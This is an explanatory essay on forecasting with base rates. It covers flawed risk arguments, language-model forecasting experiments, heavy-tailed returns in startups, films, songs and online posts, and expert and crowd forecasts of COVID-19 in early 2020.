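P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

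Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is, then the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

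Ord and his colleagues divide possible mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's calculation was sound when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The American scientists who tested a nuclear bomb in the Pacific in 1954 had a good theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

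Risk assessments of particle accelerators are a closer example. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to measure. Some physicists have given far smaller numbers, including probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of such probabilities at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

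The Brookhaven analysis had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. The formula must include a separate probability for the event if the argument is unsound, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

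That number is usually the hardest to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. An argument for an exception has an advantage here, because the base rate can supply it. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, and someone proposes a mechanism that would make the event 50% likely. A listener who gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound should calculate:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0509

The result is about 5%, which is fifty times the base rate but a tenth of the 50% we would forecast if we were sure the argument was sound. The next table keeps that 50% fixed and varies the two uncertain inputs.

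| Chance that the argument is sound | Result if the base rate is 0.1% | Result if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 25.1% | 25.5% |

Once the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, making the base rate ten times as high hardly changes the forecast. At that point, the sceptic and the advocate disagree about how likely the argument is to be sound, and they don't address that disagreement if the sceptic keeps repeating the base rate or the advocate keeps explaining the mechanism.

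### How often such arguments prove sound

Moving a forecast from 0.1% to 5.1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 54, well above that of the strong sign in the earlier example, so giving any clever argument a 10% chance is less modest than it sounds. The base rate also limits how many arguments can deserve a 5% forecast. Among 100,000 cases with a base rate of 0.1%, there are 100 events. If 2,000 of those cases came with an argument that deserved a 5% forecast, they would account for all 100. If equally persuasive arguments were available for 20,000 of the cases, most of them would have to deserve much less than 5%.

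Arguments that a case is an exception also have a base rate: the share of similar past arguments that proved sound. One could estimate it by collecting those arguments and counting the sound ones. The collection would have to include forgotten arguments, because people remember the forecaster whose argument proved sound, just as they remember the economist who predicted a crash.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how often arguments for treating a case as an exception to its base rate turn out to be wrong. Ord and his colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments contain serious flaws. One study of biomedical papers found that about 6 in 100,000 were retracted, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and his colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower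 limit, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It is a poor guide to arguments for exceptions, which are predictions about things nobody has yet observed, often made by people who want to persuade. Their failure rate is surely much higher, but "much higher than 1%" could mean 30% or 99.9%, and the forecast depends heavily on which.

The reference class problem also applies to arguments, because each argument belongs to many classes. A physicist's warning about a new reactor is both an expert's warning and a prediction of disaster, and those two classes may have very different track records. Checking how often similar arguments have been right can still help, since people may have better evidence about that than about an event that almost never happens.

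A forecaster can also check the argument step by step. If it has five steps that must all hold, and each has a 63% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 10% chance. Many people would accept those odds for each step and still be surprised by the total. But multiplying the steps can make an argument look too weak if the event could happen another way. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being sound, there is a 19% chance that at least one is, which raises the forecast in the example to nearly 10%.

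Ord and his colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations, having a team of critics attack the conclusion, and checking whether the theory also correctly predicts smaller, more common events. This last check is particularly useful for a proposed exception. If the engineer's mechanism implies that certain cracks will appear in the new dam within a year, an inspector can look for them. Finding them would support the argument only to the extent that dams without the mechanism rarely develop such cracks.

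The formula also applies to sceptics who quote a base rate of 0.1%, because they assume that the case belongs to the class, and that assumption may be wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the case belongs to a different class where the event happens 20% of the time, the forecast is about 1.1% even before anyone has proposed a mechanism. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high probabilities as well as raising extremely low ones. It makes little difference to a moderate forecast.

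### Telling language models to use base rates

Researchers can test advice about base rates by asking a language model the same questions with and without the advice. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 instructions this way against a plain control prompt. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

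Four of the instructions directly concern base rates. The table shows how each changed the Brier score compared with the control, with negative numbers indicating improvement. The main analysis, unlike the simpler one, accounted for differences in difficulty across questions and models.

| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 | −0.019 |
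| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust for this case | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Estimate rates for several reference classes and weight them | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule for each new fact | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The benefits were small and uncertain. Starting from the historical frequency improved the score by around 5%. None of the three improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis, but the two larger ones were significant in the simpler analysis, even after a correction for the number of prompts tested. Using several reference classes made no clear difference in either analysis. The Bayesian instruction worsened the score in both, by about 14% in the main one.

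A second experiment added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested combinations of the better prompts. Asking for both the historical frequency and the number out of 100 changed the score by only −0.004, and no combination reliably improved it.

Oddly, the Bayesian prompt failed even though it also told the models to start from a base rate. It differed mainly in asking them to revise the forecast for each new piece of information. Schoenegger and his colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly. The prompt also made their forecasts bolder, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt. This could happen if the models treated weak or overlapping facts as separate, decisive reasons to leave the base rate, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Boldness alone cannot be the problem, since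 asking the models to reason step by step also made them bolder and, if anything, slightly more accurate.

More recent work suggests that the problem was how the models combined the evidence. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge each piece of evidence without seeing the others. It then removes items that come from the same source and uses a fixed formula to combine the remaining judgments with a base rate. Given the same evidence, this method did better on most measures than asking the model to read everything and produce a forecast. Meehl's successors recommended the same division of labour for clinicians, with the expert assessing the facts and a formula adding them up.

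When the system predicts a quantity with a good historical record, it also discards any evidence that points to a value more than four standard deviations from the historical average. This protects it from misread numbers, which are probably far more common than real surprises of that size. But the rule would have troubled Meehl, because evidence of a real broken leg could look exactly like a misread number, and the system would discard it.

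Designers of forecasting agents still give them the traditional advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes instructions to establish the base rate first, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate. Little of this applies directly to people. The 2025 experiment tested one-off instructions on models that are now two years old, and a sentence in a prompt is not much like months of practice with feedback. Most of its questions also involved ordinary uncertainty, such as whether it would be warmer at a French weather station in a week, and the average forecast was close to 45%. Even a large effect on such questions would be weak evidence about whether a person can recognise the one exception in a thousand cases.

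## Startups and hits, where a few cases hold most of the value

In some fields, a forecaster can be right about 999 cases out of a thousand and still miss one that is worth more than the rest combined. Company values, film revenues and song downloads are heavy-tailed in this way, and so are deaths in epidemics. So although it is usually correct to predict that a new company will fail or a new film will lose money, that prediction is little help in deciding which ones to fund.

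### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto found in incomes in the 1890s. If k is the smallest possible value, then:

share of cases above x = (k/x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly large cases become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If company values follow the formula with a = 1.5, companies worth at least $400 million are one-eighth as common as those worth at least $100 million, and companies worth at least $1.6 billion are one-eighth as common as those worth at least $400 million. Heights don't follow this pattern, since many people are 10% taller than average but nobody is four times the average height.

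The same formula shows how much of the total the largest cases hold. The top q of cases (the top 1%, say) start at the size x for which (k/x)^a equals q, so x/k is q^(−1/a). As long as a is more than 1, the average of all the cases is k × a/(a − 1), and the average of those above x is x × a/(a − 1). The top group therefore holds q × x/k of the total, which simplifies to:

share held by the top q = q^((a−1)/a)

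When a = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3 and the top 1% hold about 21.5% of the total. The table lists their share for other values of a.

| Exponent a | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 10% | Cases below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 21.5% | 46% | 81% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 21.5% | 70% |

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. Of these, 65 return nothing, 25 return $1 million each, nine return $5 million each and one returns $150 million (the numbers are invented). "Most startups fail" is true here, and "this one won't return $150 million" is true of 99 companies out of 100. Yet the investor gets back $220 million on the $100 million invested. The other 99 companies together return $70 million on $99 million, a loss of about 29%.

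An average that depends on rare cases is also hard to learn from experience. For most quantities, halving the typical error in an estimated average takes four times as many cases. For a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many instead of 100. An investor whose first 50 companies include no giant will probably conclude that startups are a bad investment, even if they are a good one on average.

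### How well investors choose

Real venture returns follow this pattern. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported that more than half of the startups that received venture funding between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. About 6% returned more than five times the investment, and these produced about half of the total return. The economists also obtained the scores that partners at a large venture firm gave companies when they first invested, and found that the scores barely predicted which companies would do well.

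That was a hard test, because the firm had scored only companies it had decided to back. A university that looks only at its own students may find that entrance marks predict little, because it has already turned away applicants with low marks. Judges seem to do better when they see a wider range of companies. Sabrina Howell studied nearly 100 competitions for new ventures and found that the judges' rankings predicted early success whether or not a company won. But early success is much more common than growing into a giant company, and judges who can predict the first may not be able to predict the second.

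In *Black Swan Farming*, Paul Graham (2012), a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, valued all the companies it had funded at around $10 billion. Dropbox and Airbnb accounted for about three quarters of that. He reckoned that at most one company in each batch would matter financially. He therefore thought an investor should ignore whether a startup will probably succeed and ask whether it could succeed on a huge scale, since the two questions can conflict. He found this difficult to do in interviews.

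In an invented example, one group of founders has a 40% chance of a modest success that doubles the investment and a 0.1% chance of a giant that returns 1,000 times the money. A group of 19-year-olds with a vague plan has a 5% chance of the modest success and a 0.5% chance of the giant. For each dollar invested, the first group returns $1.80 on average and the second $5.10. Even correct base rates of success could lead an investor to choose the worse group, because they count a doubling and a thousandfold return equally.

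Graham also argues that the best ideas seem bad at first, since someone would already have taken up an obviously good one. He remembers thinking that Facebook sounded "lame". Even if he is right, seeming bad can still count against an idea, so his argument is not a reason to look for bad-sounding ideas. Suppose 1 idea in 1,000 is great, and that 80% of the great ones and 95% of the rest seem bad at first (these numbers are also invented). Most great ideas then seem bad, but seeming bad has a likelihood ratio below 1. An idea that seems bad has a 0.08% chance of being great, compared with 0.4% for one that seems good. Graham adds that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad.

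### Clues in the registration papers

In *The State of American Entrepreneurship*, Guzman and Stern (2016) studied almost 28 million business registrations filed in 32 American states between 1988 and 2014. They counted a firm as a growth firm if, within six years of registering, it sold shares to the public or another company bought it for a substantial sum. Of the firms that registered by 2008, 13,406 (0.07%) met this definition.

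Some facts from around the time of registration changed those odds greatly. Firms that registered in Delaware, whose company law outside investors often prefer, were 24 times as likely to grow as those that registered in their home state. Firms that had a patent application within a year were 90 times as likely to grow as those without one. Firms with names of three words or fewer were three times as likely to grow as those with longer names. Firms named after their founder were 70% less likely to grow than others, and those whose names suggested a local business, such as a taqueria, were 79% less likely.

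Each of these figures is for one clue alone, and the clues overlap, so multiplying the figures would exaggerate the evidence. When Guzman and Stern put patents and trademarks into the same model, the multiple for a patent fell from 90 to 50 and for a trademark from 45 to 8.

Guzman and Stern argue that founders know something about their own ambitions and the quality of their idea, and reveal it through choices, such as registering in Delaware, that cost money or only make sense for a firm that intends to grow. Re-registering there would not turn a taqueria into a technology giant. Jeff Bezos set out to build the world's biggest bookstore, but Ben & Jerry's began as a plan for a single ice cream shop, so no registration form could have revealed what it would become.

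In the 2016 version of the analysis, the 5% of firms that the model ranked highest included 69% of those that later grew. If the overall rate is 0.07%, about 1% of the firms in that top group grow, compared with about 0.02% of the rest. Anyone who quotes 0.07% for a biotechnology company with a patent and a Delaware registration is therefore ignoring evidence and greatly underestimating its chance of growth. But about 99% of the top group do not grow. The model is also of little use for predicting which firms will become giants, because 12,028 of the 13,406 growth firms were acquisitions, few of which can have been anything like Amazon.

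Investors already use some of this evidence, or something correlated with it. *Passive Versus Active Growth* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) found that the same founding choices predict which firms raise venture capital early on. But *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) found that most firms that go public or are acquired never raise venture capital, so a study of venture-backed companies alone would miss them. It found that founding choices predict success among firms without venture capital too.

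### Language models as judges of founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a careful reader could learn more from founders' careers. It gave nine language models the anonymous career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, with each history ending before the company began. Success meant being sold or going public at a valuation above $500 million, or raising more than $500 million. Only 1.9% of comparable startups achieve this, but the researchers raised the share to 9% in the test to have enough successes to measure.

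That change affects how often a model's picks are right. In a group with a 9% base rate, 29.1% of GPT-4o's picks were successes, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. With the same ratio and a base rate of 1.9%, 7.4% of its picks would be successes. The table shows this correction for four of the models.

| Model | Picks that succeeded | Successful founders it picked | Picks that would succeed at a 1.9% base rate |
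|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 2.7% |

For comparison, Chen and colleagues put the success rate of investments at 3.2% for Y Combinator and 5.6% for top venture firms. On these figures, several models beat the professionals. But the test was probably easier than real investing. The failures were companies that had raised little money and, within eight years, had not been sold, gone public or raised substantial later funding. A company that later raised $50 million and then stalled therefore seems to count as neither a success nor a failure. Giants are easier to tell from clear failures than from companies that did fairly well. Investors also have to persuade the best founders to take their money, while a model only has to pick names from a list.

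Leakage is a more serious worry, because a model trained on years of news may recognise a famous founder from the career history and report the known outcome instead of predicting it. Chen and colleagues tested for this by asking models to name 300 of the successful founders. When the career histories still included employers, universities and dates, a model with web search named 77% of the founders and a model without it named 17.2%. In the final format, which left out those details, the figures were 15.1% and 1.3%. A few smaller tests suggested that models recognised unsuccessful founders about a third as often, so recognition is itself a sign of success.

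Recognising even 1.3% of founders could matter for the most selective models. At that rate, a model would recognise about 11 of the 810 successful founders. Those 11 could explain few of the roughly 131 successes GPT-4o picked, but nearly half of DeepSeek-V3's roughly 24. In one batch of 1,500 founders where scores looked suspiciously high, o3 could name about 13 people in a sample of 300, and it had correctly picked only eight successful founders in the entire batch. Chen and colleagues found no sign in the answers that the models had used anyone's identity, and attributed the high scores to several founders with enormous earlier exits. But o3 picked 20.6% of the successes before anonymisation and 7.0% after it, and the researchers suspected that recognition explained most of the difference.

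Removing names cannot remove all hindsight. The histories still included the startup's industry, and a model trained on text about the 2010s has information about which industries produced very large companies in that decade. An investor in 2012 did not have that information.

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026), a follow-up to VCBench, used a simple statistical model instead of a language model. The model picked 224 founders from a set of 4,500 whose outcomes the organisers had kept private. Of those picks, 73 (about 33%) succeeded, but the model missed the other 332 successful founders. Much of its skill came from whether a founder had already taken a company public or sold one. In the training data, founders who had done so succeeded 22.8% of the time, and those who had done it twice succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 8.5% for everyone else. But 84% of the successful founders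 had no earlier exit, and Ihlamur found almost nothing in their careers to distinguish them from founders who failed.

Two other systems scored higher than Ihlamur's model on the benchmark's public ranking, using written summaries of the same career data. His conclusion that more than 120 experiments had reached the limit of what that data can reveal is therefore too strong. Either the careers contain more information than his model could extract, or those systems used outside knowledge, possibly including leaked outcomes. His result shows that a founder's career is weak evidence in most cases, but not whether the missing 332 were bad luck for everyone or only for a forecaster who had never met the founders or heard the idea.

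### Films and the claim that nobody knows anything

Hollywood's results are better documented than venture capital's. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. The average film grossed $17.0 million in North American cinemas (in 1982–84 dollars), but the median was $6.9 million. They roughly estimated that the median film lost $3.8 million in cinemas and that only about 22% of films made a profit there. The estimate left out marketing costs and later income from video.

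Film revenues above $40 million fitted a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.91, and film profits above $10 million fitted one with an exponent of 1.36. The second exponent implies that, among films with profits above $10 million, the most profitable tenth made about 55% of the total profits.

Big budgets did not reliably produce hits. *Waterworld* cost $175 million, had a major star and opened on more than 2,000 screens. *Home Alone* had no stars, a much smaller budget and about half as many screens at opening, but earned nearly four times as much. De Vany and Walls found that stars, sequels, genre, age rating and year together explained only 12% of the variance in profits. They took this as support for the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything" in the film business.

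Their stronger claim, that revenue forecasts have "zero precision", conflicts with their own results. At a given budget, films with a star had a 13-percentage-point higher chance of earning at least $50 million, and sequels had an 8-point higher chance. This may be because stars get better scripts, but a forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause. A studio can therefore have useful information about which films are likely to be hits, but little idea how large a hit will be.

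The claim rests on their finding that revenues have infinite variance, which is true of a Pareto distribution when its exponent, a, is less than 2. In practice, this means the measured spread jumps whenever a film sets a new record. But only about 8% of the films, or some 160, earned more than $40 million, and a sample of that size gives the exponent a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 2. The evidence for infinite variance is stronger for profits, whose exponent is much lower. Walls later studied rates of return in *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*, and also rejected the normal distribution in favour of a skewed, heavy-tailed one.

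### The same songs in eight worlds

Film records cannot show whether *Home Alone* was bound to succeed or got lucky, because it came out only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by releasing the same songs to several separate groups of listeners. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

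Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each of which started with no downloads and showed only its own counts. The songs and the kinds of people were the same in every world, so only chance and the way people influenced one another could make a song a hit in one and not in another.

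In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The winners also differed more between worlds than between two groups of independent listeners. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid, which made their popularity easier to see. This widened the gaps between songs and made it harder to predict which would win.

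Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most, so a perfect judge of music could have picked a promising group of songs but not predicted how popular any of them would become. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the audience would still make errors because of chance.

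Real markets have critics, advertising and friends who recommend things to each other, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger there, though their experiment did not measure how much stronger. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

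### Predicting what will spread online

Social media offers much larger samples. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Fewer than 3% of the links reached ten reposts, while a few spread very widely.

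Each model's score was its R², the share of the variance in outcomes that it explained. Facts about the content alone explained less than 5%. Basic facts about the poster, such as follower count, explained almost 20%, and adding the success of the poster's earlier posts raised this to 42%. For a smaller set of posts with complete data, the best model reached 48%. The poster's past success alone explained almost as much as all the other information combined.

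Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of Twitter that was well calibrated but much less accurate about single posts. When its makers grouped posts by forecast, the forecasts matched the average outcomes almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but the R² for individual posts was only 0.34.

Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users to find out how much of the error was unavoidable. Every post had a known tendency to spread, or catchiness. They started the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measured how much the distance it spread varied. When all posts were equally catchy, someone who knew all the starting conditions could explain 93% of the variance. When catchiness varied by 15% between posts, the figure fell to 60%, probably because catchier posts spread further and much more erratically. Small errors in estimating catchiness lowered it again.

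Martin and colleagues think the practical limit is not far above what they achieved. The simulation makes this plausible but does not prove it, since its result depends heavily on how much posts really differ. R² also makes some tasks look harder than they are, because it squares each error and so a few enormous cases dominate it. Predicting whether a post will pass some threshold is easier than predicting its final size. But passing a threshold is often the wrong thing for a startup investor to predict, as Graham's two groups of founders showed.

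Forecasts improve greatly once something has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues excluded such forecasts, arguing that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today" doesn't help anyone make a hit. A cinema chain can still use a film's opening weekend to decide how many screens it should keep. *PHBench* (2026), a test based on the product-launch site Product Hunt, uses some evidence of this kind. Only 0.78% of the launches the site featured in 2023 led to a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture funding, within 18 months. Those that did tended to have more votes and a higher rank on launch day.

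Forecasts about startups and hits therefore seem to fail for partly different reasons. Someone who gives every new firm the same tiny chance of growth is ignoring evidence that anyone can read on a registration form. With songs and viral posts, the Music Lab worlds and the simulated network show that much of the error would remain even with all the evidence. The two cases overlap, because startups also depend on fashion and on customers copying one another, but no experiment has repeated the same company's launch to measure how often it becomes a giant.

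### Whether winners look predictable only afterwards

Many success stories rest on patterns that are easy to find once we know who won. People study a few famous companies, notice something they share and never count the failures that shared it. An elite degree is one such trait. Among the founders whom Ihlamur's model picked, those who failed had attended slightly more prestigious universities on average than those who succeeded. A rule that favoured senior executives who had founded companies before was right 11.1% of the time, hardly better than the base rate of 9%.

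The Music Lab experiment shows why such stories are convincing. Social influence makes people within one world agree more about which songs are good, so the hits there seem to have obvious qualities in common, even though people in another world agree just as strongly about different songs. Because we live in only one world, we are likely to mistake the agreement we see for evidence that the hits were bound to succeed.

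The objection mostly doesn't apply to the registration studies, because they include every firm that registered, successful or not, and use facts from about the time each one began. Guzman and Stern did choose some clues, including short names, after looking at successful firms. But in their study of California, the World Economic Forum (2015) reported, they fitted the model to 70% of the firms and then tested it on the rest. A pattern that appeared only by coincidence among the successful firms in the first group would have failed that test.

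A real clue to a startup's success can also become more or less predictive over time. Guzman and Stern compared the number of firms that grew with the number their model predicted from each year's registrations. The ratio of actual to predicted growth fell sharply in the late 1990s and had not recovered by 2008. Firms with the same registration details had become less likely to succeed, so a forecaster still using rates from the boom would have had the wrong reference class.

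Recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes is the cleanest test, but very large companies take a decade to emerge. *YC Bench* (2026) shortens the wait by forecasting which companies in Y Combinator's winter 2026 batch will look strongest a few months later, just before they present to investors. Counting how often Google results mentioned a company before the application deadline was enough to find a substantial fraction of the leaders, a result that leaked outcomes cannot explain. But data on the companies' progress were available for only 11 of them, and early popularity may be a poor proxy for eventual size. Graham warned in 2012 that the share of a batch that raised money after presenting was useless for judging whether the batch contained a big winner, or even misleading. He thought that if every company could raise money, Y Combinator was being too cautious.

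### An investor with many bets and a founder with one

Two people who agree on the probability may still be right to act differently. In the invented portfolio of 100 startups, each company had a 1% chance of being the giant. An investor who turns them all down because each will probably fail is correct about the odds but makes a mistake, since the companies more than double the money on average. The founder of one of them has the same 1% chance, but also a 65% chance of ending up with nothing, and has no stake in the other 99 to make up for it.

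An investor can rely on the average return only if the portfolio is large enough. If each company has an independent 1% chance of becoming a giant, a fund that backs 30 companies has a 26% chance of holding at least one, and most such funds would lose money even though the average return is excellent. A fund with 100 companies has a 63% chance, and one with 300 has a 95% chance. Investors can also put in a little money at first and more once a company shows signs of growth, while a founder usually commits several years from the start.

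An investor and a founder may disagree when someone offers to buy the company. Suppose the founder can take $10 million now or continue with a 2% chance of $1 billion and otherwise nothing. Continuing is worth $20 million on average, so an investor with equal stakes in hundreds of similar companies should want all of them to refuse. But 49 out of 50 founders who refuse will get nothing, so a founder can understand heavy tails and still take the $10 million. Graham accepts that choice. He writes that Y Combinator holds so many companies that it can leave the decision to the founders. He and his partners had sold their own startup, Viaweb, for $50 million without holding out for more.

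An investor's portfolio also holds fewer independent bets than companies. The firms that Americans founded in 1996 were the most successful group Guzman and Stern recorded, and later groups did much worse despite similar prospects. If a fund bought 300 startups during a single boom, all of them could depend on that boom continuing.

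## Pandemics, where the record understates the worst case

A startup investor can wait for one giant company to pay for all the failures, but in epidemics the rare extreme case is a loss that the earlier small outbreaks don't offset. Most new diseases never cause a pandemic, so a forecaster who knew the recent record had some reason to be calm when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019.

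### What to count in January 2020

The record of the virus's closest relatives was reassuring. SARS killed about 800 people in 2003, and MERS, which appeared in 2012, had killed 858 by early 2020. Both were coronaviruses that had crossed from animals to people, and neither caused a pandemic.

Other counts were less comforting. In early February the physician Krutika Kuppalli and a co-author listed threats that had emerged over the previous 40 years, including seven viruses: HIV, SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Nipah, Ebola and Zika. Two of the seven caused deadly pandemics. HIV has killed around 30 million people, and the H1N1 flu of 2009 killed at least 150,000. One could also count years instead of viruses. *Pandemic risk*, a study from before COVID-19, found six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. That is roughly one every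 50 years, or a 2% chance each year.

Accurate counts therefore gave zero out of two, two out of seven, and 2% a year. The 2% is too low because it is the chance of a flu pandemic in a year about which nothing else is known, and by late January people knew that a new virus was spreading. Two in seven is too high a starting point for a virus that doctors have just found in a few dozen people, because the list of seven includes only diseases that had already become famous.

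Evidence about this particular virus arrived quickly. China confirmed on 20 January that it passed from person to person, according to the timeline in *Experts shmexperts* (2020). Within days the government had restricted travel for tens of millions of people. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each case up to 18 January had infected 2.6 others on average, with a range of 1.5 to 3.5.

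It was less clear whether people could spread the virus before they felt ill. On 30 January the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a report of a person who had infected others without having symptoms. In March John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, objected in *Coronavirus disease 2019* that the patient did have symptoms (Ioannidis, 2020). He was right about the patient, but later studies found that people often pass the virus on in the day or two before they fall ill.

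### Forecasts from January to March

Chatham House's comment *New Coronavirus Outbreak*, dated 23 January 2020, was subtitled "Concern Is Warranted, Panic Is Not". Three days later Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, called for governments to restrict movement at once. They argued that past epidemics were a poor guide to how fast this one would spread because people now travel much more. They also thought early estimates of contagiousness were too low, since a few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections and a small sample may miss them.

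The warning was early and its practical advice was specific, but it gave no probability, so nobody can score it against other forecasts. Most of the warning would have applied equally well to SARS. It also argued that reported death rates were too low because deaths lag behind diagnoses. The lag did lower the reported rates, but doctors were missing most of the mild cases, which raised the rates by more.

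On 20 February, superforecasters at Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, as Scott Alexander recounted in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). Superforecasters are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed on 19 March, when the count was already above 200,000.

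A low number was defensible on 20 February. The official count was about 76,000, with all but about 1,000 cases in China, and China was reporting fewer new cases. For the total to reach 200,000, the count in other countries had to double about seven times in four weeks. One surprise also doesn't prove bad calibration.

The forecast is harder to excuse two weeks later. By 5 March other countries had about 15,000 cases, a total that had doubled nearly four times in a fortnight. It would have to double only three more times in the next fortnight for the count to reach 200,000. Yet the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* reports that the superforecasters had still seen no reason to revise their 3%. If so, they were ignoring evidence, because extending the trend would have taken the count well past 200,000.

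Specialists also guessed too low. A survey of experts on 17 February asked whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. In a survey a month later, 18 experts expected an average of about 20,000 American cases by the end of March. The count was 122,653, and only three of the experts had included it in their 80% range, according to *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*. All of them were working from the same poor testing data, so the other 15 did not make independent errors. The comparison first found the experts somewhat more accurate than Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but an update with more questions found Metaculus more accurate.

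Metaculus users did expect a large number of infections. Scientific American's *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis* reported their median forecast as 622 million worldwide, with a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million. The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge because official counts missed most infections.

On 17 March, Ioannidis (2020) warned in the essay *A fiasco in the making?* that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data. He thought anywhere from 0.05% to 1% of infected Americans could die. In one scenario, 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, or about 10,000 people. In another, 40 million people died worldwide. He later insisted that the 10,000 was one end of a range and not a prediction, which is a fair reading of the essay.

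Even so, the low scenario appears to have underestimated the share of people infected by much more than the fatality rate. About 353,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, as Alexander noted in *Mantic Monday*. If the true fatality rate was 0.6%, twice the scenario's figure, those deaths imply about 59 million infections. That is 18% of the population, or 18 times the share the scenario assumed.

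### Why the outbreak did not stop at 1%

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. With an R of 2.6, one case leads to 2.6 cases in the next round of infection, 6.8 in the round after, and about 14,000 in the tenth, which comes after two months if a round takes six days. With an R of 0.9, the tenth round averages about a third of a case, and the whole chain averages ten people, including the first. An outbreak of a few thousand cases could therefore be nearly over or at the start of a pandemic, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the number of cases alone.

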